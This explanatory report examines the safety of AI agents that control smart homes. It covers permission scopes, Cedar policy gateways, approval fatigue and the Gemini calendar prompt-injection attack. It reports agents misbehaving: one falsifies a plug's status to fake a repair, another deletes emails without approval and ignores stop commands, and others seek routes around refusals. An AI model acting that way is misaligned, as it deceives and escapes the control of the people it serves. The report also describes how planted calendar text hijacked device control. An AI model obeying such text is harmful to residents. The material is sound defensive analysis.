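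Unlinking an agent does not undo its last command either. If the agent had set the thermostat to 12 °C, somebody would still have to turn it up. It is therefore safest to disconnect an agent when a resident is at home and can check the settings afterwards.

### Narrow and wide access in Home Assistant

Home Assistant offers a clearer choice between its narrow "Device control" tools and the wider set described earlier. Each set has its own web address, and the "Device control" address doesn't require an administrator account. A household can therefore give the agent an ordinary user account and that address, without giving it access to the rest of the system.

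The main address gives an agent much broader access. According to Home Assistant, an option that is on by default also gives the agent any sets of tools that other software adds to the hub later. The agent's authority can therefore grow after the approval, as it can with Google's new devices. Home Assistant left the option off for people who had set up the connection before it was introduced. The read-only option applies only to the main address, so an agent that uses the narrow one can always operate the devices it can see.

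The narrow route also lets the household check what the agent sees, because Home Assistant provides a text snapshot of the exposed devices. However, the connection does not support MCP notifications, so the hub cannot use it to alert an agent when a device fails. The agent has to check the devices' status repeatedly, or the household needs a separate alarm.

The Oregon State researchers, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, rejected the narrow interface for their agent because it excluded all administrative tasks. They wanted an agent that could deal with failures such as broken automations and offline connections to other services. An agent that can only switch exposed devices on and off can report that the heating has disappeared from the hub, but it cannot reload the software that connects the two. The researchers also wanted to give the agent more autonomy and to control its access more finely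 than the narrow interface allowed.

They therefore used Home Assistant's REST API, a general interface for other programs, with a temporary token that simulated a privileged user's access. A Home Assistant token carries the rights of the user who created it, so their handwritten tools were the main protection. If a household also gave such an agent a general tool for sending web requests, and the agent could read the token, it could bypass the handwritten tools.

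In a later experiment, reported in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave agents broad access to a home with simulated devices, through more than 90 tools. One agent could not reconnect a television plug after a power cut, so it sent a message that changed the plug's status in the hub to "online". It then treated this status as proof that the repair had worked. If it had done the same to a heating controller, the resident would have missed the fault, and any alarm that relied on the hub's record would not have gone off.

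Broad access can also make it harder to tell who caused a problem. With one login option of the community-built server *ha mcp dev*, everyone who signs in shares the same Home Assistant credentials. The hub then has no separate user account for each person's agent, so the household cannot rely on its records to show whose agent turned off the boiler.

### What coarse permissions did in 2016

Earlence Fernandes, Jaeyeon Jung and Atul Prakash found a similar problem in apps for Samsung's SmartThings hub. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), they reported that more than 55% of the 499 apps they examined had more authority than they needed.

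Part of the cause was that SmartThings grouped commands into "capabilities", and even a careful developer had to request a whole capability. An app that locked the front door every night needed only the command to lock, but the same capability also let it unlock the door.

SmartThings also gave an app access to a whole device when the resident had approved only one of the device's functions. An app allowed to check a door lock's battery could therefore also control the lock. The researchers built an app that appeared to monitor batteries but stole the door's PIN code when a resident set it. Another test app sent a false signal that holiday mode had ended, so the lights stopped making the empty house look occupied. It needed no permission to control the lights, because a different app controlled them and responded to the signal.

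The newer designs fix some of this. At least for doors, Google's ban on unlocking separates two commands that SmartThings had combined. Home Assistant goes further on the second problem because it treats each function of a device as a separate entity, so a household can expose the lock's battery level to the narrow interface without exposing the lock.

Permissions for most other devices are still coarse. Google's rules for apps describe switches for types of device and, in sensitive cases, for individual devices, but not for particular commands or values, so an agent that needs to read the bedroom temperature to warn about a cold room would probably also be able to change it. The same is true of a thermostat exposed to an agent in Home Assistant, unless the household makes the whole connection read-only. A Home Assistant user who accepts the default settings gives the agent far more authority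 than the SmartThings apps had.

Holiday mode also remains a weak point. Many Home Assistant users have a virtual "away" switch that turns down the heating and switches off several sockets. An agent that can operate this switch indirectly controls everything connected to it, including devices the household chose not to expose. Before exposing such a switch, a household should check which automations respond to it.

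Excessive permissions are also harder to detect in an agent than in an app. Fernandes and colleagues could compare each app's permissions with the commands in its code. An agent has no fixed list of commands, and the access it needs changes with the request. It may need the car charger tonight and the thermostat tomorrow, so a household that approves access only once will tend to allow everything the agent might ever need. A better design would grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards. Neither Google's rules for apps nor Home Assistant's standard settings work this way.

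### What blocking locks leaves open

The ban on unlocking doors mainly protects against intruders. It is sensible, especially because an outsider could hijack an agent through text it reads, as in the calendar attack on Gemini covered later. But many of the worst accidents in an unattended home involve devices that Google has not announced a ban on.

Heating is the clearest example. A low thermostat setting is a normal command that saves money on a mild night. During a week of hard frost, it could burst the pipes in an empty house or endanger an elderly resident, and the hub would still record the command as successful. Banning the agent from turning down the heating would make it useless for saving energy, so the limit has to depend on the temperature and who is at home.

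Many oven manufacturers require somebody to press a remote-start button on the appliance before an app can switch it on. This protects the household whatever the agent's permissions are, but it does not detect a tea towel left on the hob after the button was pressed. A cheap electric heater on a smart plug has no such button, so if its own switch is on, it starts as soon as the plug supplies power.

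Plugs are difficult to protect because the hub can detect only whether a plug is on or off and, with some models, how much power it is supplying. The same command could switch off a lamp, a freezer or a CPAP machine. In their simulated homes, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez labelled each device as critical or non-critical so that the agents could tell them apart. The critical devices included CPAP machines and heating. One agent, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, switched off the refrigerator's plug despite its "critical" label.

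A missing permission stops a command, even though the model may ignore a label. The simplest protection for medical equipment is to plug it directly into the wall. If the family wants to monitor its power use, they can use a meter with no switch. The agent does need to control the heating, so the family needs a rule that checks every heating command, such as one that refuses any setpoint below 16 °C while somebody is at home.

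## Fixed rules between agent and devices: a Cedar policy for Home Assistant

In *Childproofing the Control Plane* (February 2026), Phil Windley, who has written about connected devices for almost fifteen years, proposed putting a policy check between a home's AI agent and Home Assistant. The check's rules would be written in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon created for deciding who may do what in a computer system.

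Windley wanted an agent to warm his bedroom while he was watching television in the basement. He planned to use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. When he wrote the proposal, he had not yet connected OpenClaw, Cedar and Home Assistant, so nobody had tried these rules in a real house.

He had already connected OpenClaw to Cedar in a demonstration that *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) describes. The modified agent stops before each tool call and asks a separate Cedar service whether the call is allowed. If the service refuses, the agent receives the reason, sometimes with a hint about what the rules would allow, and makes a new plan. In a later version, which *Beyond Denial* (2026) describes, the rules also guide the agent while it plans.

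### How Cedar decides

Each request to Cedar has four parts:

- The principal is whoever is asking, in this case the agent.
- The action is the command, such as `lock.unlock`.
- The resource is the device, such as the front-door lock.
- The context holds any other relevant facts, such as the time, whether anyone is home, or the temperature the agent wants to set.

A rule either permits or forbids requests that match it. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine refuses a request unless at least one permit rule matches, and one matching forbid rule overrides any number of permits. If a rule causes an error, for example because it refers to a fact missing from the request, Cedar ignores that rule and decides using the others.

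AWS, Amazon's cloud division, used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar refuses requests by default, that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. These proofs cover only the engine that evaluates the rules, so they can't show that a household has written the right ones.

### "Make the house comfortable"

Windley uses this request to show how an agent could go too far. A thermostat change is a reasonable response, but an agent might also unlock a door to let in some air. Suppose it also tries to disable the automation that turns the heating down at 22:30. His sample rules would give these results:

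| Proposed tool call | Rule that applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Set the bedroom heat pump to 21 °C | A "permit" for climate and lighting commands on "comfort devices" | Allowed |
| Unlock the front door | A "forbid" for unlocking any security device | Refused |
| Disable the 22:30 automation | A "forbid" for lasting changes to security and system devices | Refused |

Cedar would refuse the unlock command even without the "forbid" rule, because no rule permits it. The "forbid" rule would still block the command if a resident later added a broad permission such as "the agent may operate everything in the hall". Google's ban on unlocking doors has a similar effect, but the household can't extend it to other devices.

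The third refusal also holds if the household forgot to list the automation as a system device, because no rule permits the change. The refusal protects the stored automation but doesn't guarantee that the heating goes down, since the rules allow the agent to set the thermostat back to 21 °C at 22:31 every night.

### Keeping the setpoint between 17 and 24 °C

Windley's rules limit which devices the agent can control but not which temperatures it can choose. The following illustrative rule adds a range:

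```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"openclaw",
  action == Action::"climate.set_temperature",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has temperature &&
  context.temperature >= 17 &&
  context.temperature <= 24
};
```

It refuses any temperature command from the agent unless the command specifies a temperature from 17 to 24 °C. The gateway, the program that intercepts the tool calls, has to copy the requested temperature into the context. Amazon's commercial service for agents already passes tool parameters to Cedar this way, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*.

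The phrase `context has temperature` makes the rule refuse temperature ranges, which Home Assistant accepts in place of a single temperature. Without it, a rule forbidding temperatures below 17 or above 24 would cause an error if an agent requested "between 10 and 30", because the request contains no single temperature. Cedar would then ignore the rule, and the general permission for comfort devices would let the command through. The longer rule also refuses harmless ranges. It works only with whole degrees, because using Cedar's `>=` operator on decimals would cause the same kind of error. For a thermostat with half-degree steps, the gateway could count in tenths of a degree.

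The rule would stop the agent from setting the bedroom to 28 °C after misreading "warm the bedroom by ten". It would also stop a setting of 12 °C during a hard frost. But it misses several other ways to make the house too cold or damage the equipment:

- **Switching the heating off.** This is a separate command, `climate.set_hvac_mode`, which Windley's rules permit. The temperature command can also carry a mode, so "20 °C, mode off" passes the check. The household would need to restrict the "off" mode in both commands, at least in winter.
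- **Changing the setpoint every minute.** An agent that alternates between 18 and 23 °C never leaves the range, but it could make a heat pump restart constantly and wear out the compressor.
- **Leaving a bad setting alone.** If somebody has already set the thermostat to 12 °C, the rule does nothing, because it only checks new commands from the agent.

The last gap also limits what the gateway can detect. The gateway can log the agent's attempt to unlock a door at three in the morning, and it should alert a resident after refusing the command. Cedar also reports which rules caused errors, so the gateway could refuse any command that triggers one. Neither measure would detect a cold bedroom, so the house still needs an independent watchdog.

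### Limits on frequency and spending

Cedar evaluates each request using the rules and the facts it receives at that moment, and keeps no record of earlier requests. To limit the agent to four heating changes an hour, the gateway has to count the changes and add the total to the context so that a rule can forbid the fifth. The count should include both temperature and mode commands, since either can restart the heat pump, and it should persist when the gateway restarts.

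Spending is harder to limit. Suppose the household allows the agent to spend up to £5 on electricity overnight. Charging the car would cost £4.20 and heating the water tank £1.50. Checking each command separately would allow both, because each costs less than £5, and the household would spend £5.70. The gateway has to set aside £4.20 when it approves charging the car, which leaves 80p for everything else.

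*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) shows how such a record can fail, using the example of agents that make purchases. If two agents check the remaining budget at the same moment, both may find enough left and spend the same money. Checking the budget and reserving the money therefore have to happen in a single step.

A lost reply causes another problem. If the charger doesn't confirm that it has started, the car may or may not be charging. Releasing the £4.20 immediately could lead to overspending, so the gateway should keep it reserved until it has checked the charger. Ordinary software would repeat the command with the same identifier, so the charger's system could recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead change the details of the request, split it into parts or switch to another tool, as Zhou and Zhang point out. It might try the car's own app, for example,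 so the budget should apply to the car rather than to a particular command.

On a dynamic tariff, the gateway also has to reserve money before it knows exactly how much electricity the car will use. A high estimate protects the budget but may block a load the household could have afforded.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

Telling the agent "ask me before you turn off the heating" is much easier than writing rules in Cedar, but it is unsafe because the agent may act without asking. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway, hundreds of them according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

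The same workflow had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces a long conversation with a summary to make room for more text. The summary left out her instruction to wait. She twice told the agent to stop, in different words, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes (Tom's Hardware, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*). The details come from Yue's own posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says more cautiously that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails.

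Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested Yue's explanation with a similar task. Their agent, running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. Before compaction, it deleted nothing without permission in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem, but an agent can also disobey an instruction that is still in its context.

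More capable models lose instructions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of leading models from early 2026, the first summary of a programming task dropped about one of its three rules on average. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The loss is hard to notice because an agent can continue the job competently from such a summary.

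Better summaries would help. Wang and colleagues built a tool that stores such instructions separately and adds them back after compaction, and it kept more than 90% of them. That rate is good enough for a preference about the tone of an email, but not for a rule that keeps the heating on in January. After the incident, Yue's agent saved her instruction in its memory as a "hard rule". This makes the instruction less likely to disappear, but it still works only if the agent obeys it.

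A Cedar rule stays outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove it. With a rule that requires approval to turn off the heating, the gateway would refuse the command unless the Cedar context showed that a resident had approved it. The gateway must record that approval itself, because otherwise the agent could approve its own request.

### Who writes the rules

App developers traditionally decide which permissions their apps need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no developer to do this, because its task may be a single sentence the user typed a minute ago. In a home, whichever resident is most comfortable with code would have to decide the agent's permissions.

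Even an expert can get the rules wrong. Windley's rule for the garage forbids an action called `garage.open_door`, but his list of Home Assistant commands contains `cover.open_cover`, which operates both garage doors and blinds. The rule also requires the device to equal the group "garage devices" instead of belong to it. Because of these errors, the rule would never match a command to open a real garage door. Nobody would notice at first, because Cedar refuses the command by default. But if the household later let the agent open all "covers" so that it could manage the blinds, the agent could also open the garage.

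One of Windley's heating rules can also override the time limit in another. The first lets the agent heat the bedroom only between 18:00 and 23:59 and only when somebody is home. The second lets it control all comfort devices at any time. A household that copied both would get no time limit, because one matching permission is enough. To enforce the limit, it would have to write a "forbid" rule. Windley calls his examples intentionally simple and means them as illustrations, but many households would probably copy them unchanged.

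Cedar can check rules against a list of valid actions and devices, which should catch a rule that names a command that doesn't exist. It can't detect a valid rule that fails to do what the resident intended. Before relying on a rule, a household should disconnect the devices and send the gateway some commands it ought to refuse.

Researchers have tried to make rules easier to write. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems for setting an agent's permissions and found that none fully combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a language model that sorts tools into plain categories, such as "delete" or "spend", so that users can write one rule for each category. When a rule banned a whole category, the system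 failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it, which is too unreliable for locks or heating. It would be better for the hub's maker to supply tested rules and ask the household only for a few numbers, such as the lowest acceptable temperature.

The agent also needs to be kept from bypassing the rules. In Windley's demonstration, the check is part of the agent's own software. OpenClaw could bypass it if it could read the Home Assistant token, as with the Oregon State agent's handwritten tools. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so this could happen without malicious intent. Yan placed the check in a separate program between the agent and its MCP tools. A household could do the same, store the token only in that program, and run the program on a computer the agent can't access.

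### Wrong facts and harmful combinations

Some rules depend on who is at home. A family going on holiday may want the agent to lower the heating to 12 °C, so they add an exception to the setpoint rule for when the house is empty. If a presence sensor mistakes a dog for a person, as in an example Windley describes, the exception doesn't apply and the error only wastes energy. Failing to detect a person is dangerous. If the system tracks residents by their phones, it would treat a grandfather asleep with his phone switched off as absent, and the agent could let the house cool to 12 °C.

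Missing data can also remove protection. If a "forbid" rule depends on whether someone is home and the sensor is offline, Cedar ignores the rule. The gateway should assume somebody is home when presence data is missing. Zhou and Zhang distinguish more generally between information that helps an agent decide and information that gives it more authority. A calendar entry about a holiday could help the agent plan the heating, but it shouldn't unlock the 12 °C setting. A resident could unlock it with a holiday switch that the agent can't operate.

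Commands that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together, for example when several large appliances overload the main fuse. The gateway can prevent such an overload by including the house's current power use and any loads it has just approved in each request. Privacy is harder to protect, because an agent may have good reasons both to read the presence sensors and to send messages, but with both permissions it could tell a stranger that the house is empty.

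Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that checks on single tool calls miss such chains. Their system records how information moves between tools and applies rules to the whole path. It could, for example, block a message that follows a reading from a presence sensor. It stopped every attack in their tests, but they assumed that an agent oversteps only when outside text manipulates it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle an agent that overloads the fuse while trying to save money. Somebody also has to identify the dangerous combinations in advance.

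### When approval stops protecting the household

When the rules are uncertain, the agent can ask a resident. Yan tested how well this works by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that an automatic reviewer had flagged. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action.

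| Method | Average number of approval requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Automatic review first | 10.0 | 54% |
| Rules written in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Fatigue can't fully explain this, since the group that answered the most requests blocked the most actions. People may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests. The study lasted about eleven minutes and people's choices had no real consequences, so they might be more careful with their own homes, or less careful after a month of requests.

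*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files from people who use agents on their computers. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem. Some users had turned on a mode that allows everything to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request had shown a command without making its effect clear. A request to approve `climate.set_hvac_mode: off` has the same flaw, whereas "Turn off the heating tonight? It will be −6 °C outside" lets the resident judge the effect.

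An app's approval setting may also let some actions through without approval. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude in mid-2026 with the setting "Needs approval", Claude once created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A household that wants a firm approval step should therefore put it in the gateway.

The gateway should rarely prompt residents for approval. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related actions into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Before bed, a resident could approve a single plan to charge the car for up to £5, run the dishwasher once and keep the bedroom between 17 and 20 °C until 7 am. The gateway would allow any command within the plan and refuse all others, and the approval would expire in the morning.

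Overnight, an unanswered request should normally count as a refusal, but this can be dangerous for heating. The rules should let the agent restore the heating to 17 °C at any hour without approval, so that it doesn't have to wake anyone if a fault has left the heating off and the bedroom is down to 13 °C. The gateway should then alert the resident that something had switched the heating off.

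## Commands hidden in a calendar invitation: the Gemini attack

In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that an outsider could operate devices in a home by sending the resident a calendar invitation. The invitation's title contained instructions written for Gemini, Google's AI assistant. When the resident asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title along with the rest of the calendar. Later in the same conversation, it turned on the boiler without the resident asking it to. In other tests it opened the windows or switched on the lights, also without a request.

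This kind of prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text. Developers train models to follow only the user's part, which makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. An ordinary calendar program would have displayed the strange title without acting on it.

### How an invitation reached the boiler

Gemini used separate agents for the calendar and the home, and an orchestrator decided which one to call. Google had built in some protection by letting only the orchestrator start an agent and by keeping each agent's working text private. But the calendar agent's answer, including the event titles, went back to the orchestrator, which could also call the home agent. An attacker with no access to the home could therefore get text into a session that had the resident's permission to operate devices.

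The attacker needed the resident's email address, and the invitation had to appear in the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded by email. The last setting is an easy precaution for a household whose agent reads the calendar. Accepting known senders is weaker, because the attacker could be a former partner or a colleague. Neither setting protects against commands planted in emails or shared documents.

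The demonstrated attack also required the resident to ask about the calendar. An agent that plans overnight car charging would read the calendar every evening without being asked, and the resident might be asleep when the windows opened. The Vienna scheduling agent is vulnerable in this way, and its filters don't cover event titles.

### What the risk ratings measure

Nassi, Cohen and Yair analysed 14 scenarios in five classes of threat: corrupting one conversation, corrupting the assistant's long-term memory, misusing the tools of the agent that read the planted text, starting a different agent, and starting an app on the phone. The attacks on home devices belong to the fourth class, and the fifth includes streaming video of the victim through Zoom. They demonstrated 11 of the scenarios, inferred that phishing and a self-spreading email attack would also work, and relied on someone else's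 earlier demonstration for the memory attack.

They rated each scenario's likelihood using six factors, such as the skill, equipment and preparation time an attacker would need. They then rated the harm to safety, privacy, finances and daily life, and used the worst of the four. A matrix combined likelihood and harm into one risk rating. For the home devices, the results were:

| Action | Worst harm considered | Original risk | Risk with defences |
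|---|---|---|---|
| Open the windows | Critical: somebody could photograph the resident | Critical | Medium |
| Turn on the boiler | Moderate harm to safety | High | Low |
| Switch the lights | Moderate harm to safety | High | Low |

The researchers report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but their list contains 10 such threats out of 14, or 71%.

"Very likely", the rating for almost every scenario, means that the attack is easy to carry out, not that it often works or that people often try it. The ratings fit an occupied home better than an empty one. The researchers treated the disruption from the boiler as minor because somebody can easily turn it off, although they recognised that a resident who is away might not notice for days. For the windows, they considered photography and burglary but not frost damage, and none of the scenarios involved turning the heating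 off.

The lower ratings in the last column are estimates, not results from repeating the attacks. The researchers assumed that an assistant had five defences, which partly overlap with Google's changes. They estimated that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation, so they reduced the likelihood to "unlikely" and left the harm unchanged.

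That estimate now looks optimistic. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Yair himself bypassed Google's new confirmation step, again reaching windows, boilers and lights, and that Google fixed the flaw in November 2025. There is no evidence that anyone used the method against real victims.

### What Google changed

The researchers reported the original attacks to Google in February 2025, six months before they published. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five additions to the training of the model itself:

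- Separate machine-learning models look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other content, and filter them out.
- Extra instructions around the content remind Gemini to stick to the user's task.
- Gemini removes suspicious links and doesn't load external images.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions.
- A notice tells the user when Google has blocked an attack.

Google told the researchers that the confirmations also cover device control. This is the most useful change for a home because it can stop a command even after the planted text has caused the model to issue it. The notices help only with attacks that Google detects.

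In April 2026, Gavish wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection requires ongoing defence rather than a single fix. Google now uses a central policy engine to manage some defences, including confirmations and limits on which tools Gemini may use in succession. Engineers can change these rules faster than they can retrain a model.

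These changes protect Gemini, but a household that connects a different agent through Home MCP depends largely on that agent's own defences. If the agent also reads the household's email, it can both receive text from outsiders and control devices, the same combination that made the calendar attack possible.

### How well current models resist

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models. Its 41 scenarios included home automation. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for,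 so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt.

Newer models do better on tests of this type. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts: 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

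The results change when the attacker is stronger. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to search for attacks, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, so the results show what each model can resist by itself.

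| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Kurakin and colleagues did not test Claude or GPT models. The last three models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. This makes them attractive to a household that wants to keep its data at home, but they had almost no resistance to the attacks in these tests.

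A resident would notice hundreds of strange invitations, but an attacker could practise on a private copy of the assistant first. Resistance also depends on the attacker's model. The attacking agents in the table ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, and Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of the scenarios for 150 attempts. When weaker models searched for attacks, it resisted at least 96%. A good score can therefore become outdated as attackers get better models, even if the assistant stays the same.

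The test is also relevant to homes because the planted goals were ordinary tool calls, unrelated to the user's task, in areas that included thermostats, lighting and appliances. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because the request looks like theft, but setting a thermostat to 12 °C looks harmless.

Planted text may be harder to resist when it resembles the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared attacks that had a fixed goal with attacks that pushed the agent towards an incorrect version of its current task. On one set of tasks, the success rate within three attempts was 2.3% for the first kind and 32.4% for the second against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.5% and 7.5% against Claude Opus 5. On another set, the second kind succeeded 16.5% of the time against Opus 5. In a home, a resident might ask for a heating schedule and get one with the wrong temperatures. The resident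 would expect to see thermostat commands, so only the temperatures would look wrong.

### Keeping outside text away from the devices

Planted text sometimes fools even the best models, so a household needs protection that still works when this happens. The main options are confirming physical actions, separating reading from acting, and tracking where each instruction came from.

**Confirmation** is the easiest to add. It takes the resident's time and attention, and people who see too many requests may approve bad ones, as the previous section described. The hub should write the question from the actual tool call, for example "Open the bedroom window?" If the agent writes the question, planted text can influence the wording.

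Nassi, Cohen and Yair also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, as a last resort. This interrupts the user less than a confirmation does, but it gives no protection overnight, because the command runs if nobody responds.

**Separating reading from acting** suits scheduled jobs better. To charge a car, the agent only needs to know from the calendar when the resident has to leave. One model with no device tools could read the calendar and return a departure time. Ordinary code would check that the answer was a valid time and discard everything else. A second model would receive "07:30" and control the charger without seeing any event titles.

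Separating Gemini's agents did not prevent the attack because free text could still pass between them. If they could pass only a time, a malicious invitation could still set the wrong charging deadline, which might leave the car uncharged or make charging more expensive, but it could not open a window.

This design makes the agent less flexible. If a real calendar entry says "Grandma staying, keep the spare room warm", the second model will never receive it, and a resident will have to give the instruction directly. The household also has to decide in advance which facts may reach the second model. "Away from 1 to 14 January" looks as harmless as a departure time, but if the entry is false, it could lead the agent to turn down the heating in an occupied house.

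**Tracking the source of an instruction** keeps more of that flexibility. The software labels information as coming from the resident, a sensor or an outsider, and keeps the label as the information moves between tools. A fixed rule can then block a command to open a window if an outsider's text influenced that command. The system by Ji and colleagues described earlier takes a similar approach. Kurakin and colleagues point to two other designs, CaMeL and FIDES, that build security into the whole agent instead of relying on the model.

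Such labels can spread too far. If the software treats everything the agent does in an evening as suspect because it read one outside email, the agent can no longer run the dishwasher without approval. But if the software removes labels too readily, planted text gets through. Somebody also has to decide which sources to trust, and for what. An electricity supplier's price data should influence when the car charges, but it shouldn't be able to unlock anything.

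A related defence from the Gemini study is to plan each task twice, once with the outside material and once without it, and to check with the user when the two plans differ. This could catch a boiler command that appears only after the assistant reads an invitation. The defence works badly for car charging, because the calendar is supposed to change the plan. The household would get a question on most evenings and pay for twice as much computing.

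For an agent that works at night, separation is the best starting point because it doesn't require anyone to be awake. The household can allow a few checked values through and require confirmation for any physical action outside the agreed plan. The hub should also send its own message whenever a window opens or the boiler starts unexpectedly. Dziemian and colleagues collected attacks in which an agent carried out a planted command and then gave the user a normal-looking reply, so the agent's summary is not enough.

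### Speech, screens and a real fall

An agent with a camera or microphone also receives text and speech not meant for it, and may act on them even if nobody has planned an attack. For example, a character on television may say "turn off the lights", or a visitor may say it to a child.

*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 short video clips that researchers acted out in a home. In 14 clips, the correct response was not to act, for example because the speech came from a television or a yoga pose only looked like a fall. Of the other three, two showed genuine commands and one showed a real fall. Each system could act, refuse or ask the user.

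A system that never acts gets 14 of the 17 clips right, an accuracy of 82%, but it ignores both commands and does nothing for the injured person on the floor. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted separately how often a system acted when it shouldn't and how often it acted when it should.

| System | Acted wrongly (14 clips) | Acted when needed (3 clips) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 82% |
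| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 18% |
| One model with video | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| The same model with video and a speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 59% |
| Three models in specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| A model judging between two others | 1 | 1 | 65% |

The three specialists had the highest accuracy of any AI system in the test, but they refused to act in any of the clips. Adding a transcript made the single model more dangerous without helping it carry out any command. No AI system responded to the fall.

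The sample is tiny and the models were small open ones, so the results are weak evidence of how today's leading models would perform. The researchers wrote down what a typical wake-word, posture or text detector would do in each scene instead of measuring it. They assumed that each detector would always respond to the relevant cue, but a real fall sensor can miss a fall.

The argument for two separate scores doesn't depend on the sample. Suppose a camera checks 200 moments a day for a year, and the resident falls once. A system that never raises an alarm would miss the only fall but still be right 72,999 times out of 73,000, an accuracy of 99.999%.

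*INFUSE* (2026) found that only 8.4% of planted-text attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with an average of 19.6% across the models. But under attack, Haiku completed only 52.6% of its ordinary tasks, down from 75.0%. An attacker who can't take control of the heating might still stop the agent from managing it, which could be just as harmful in January.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using a sensitive sensor to detect possible falls and a model to filter out false alarms. They calculate that choosing the better of the simple detectors and the video model for each clip would give 94% accuracy, but they haven't built a system that can choose. Their results also show that using the model as a filter is risky, since every AI system they tested would have failed to confirm the real fall.

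A safer design would let the model delay the alarm but not cancel it. When the sensor detects a possible fall, the speaker could ask whether the resident is all right and call for help if nobody answers within a minute. When the system asks permission to open a window, however, it should treat silence as a refusal.

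## Heating that failed unnoticed: the Nest thermostat fault of 2016

In January 2016, a bug in a software update shut down Nest thermostats in homes across the United States during a cold spell. Nest's Learning Thermostat was among the best-known smart home devices. The fault didn't involve an AI agent or an attacker, but an agent that manages heating relies on devices that can fail in the same way.

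Nick Bilton, a New York Times writer, described the failure of his own thermostat in a column that also appeared on NDTV as *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*. He had set it to 70 °F (21 °C) for the night. At 4 a.m., a crying baby woke the parents. The thermometer in the baby's room read 64 °F (18 °C), and the Nest was off.

### A bug that took two weeks to appear

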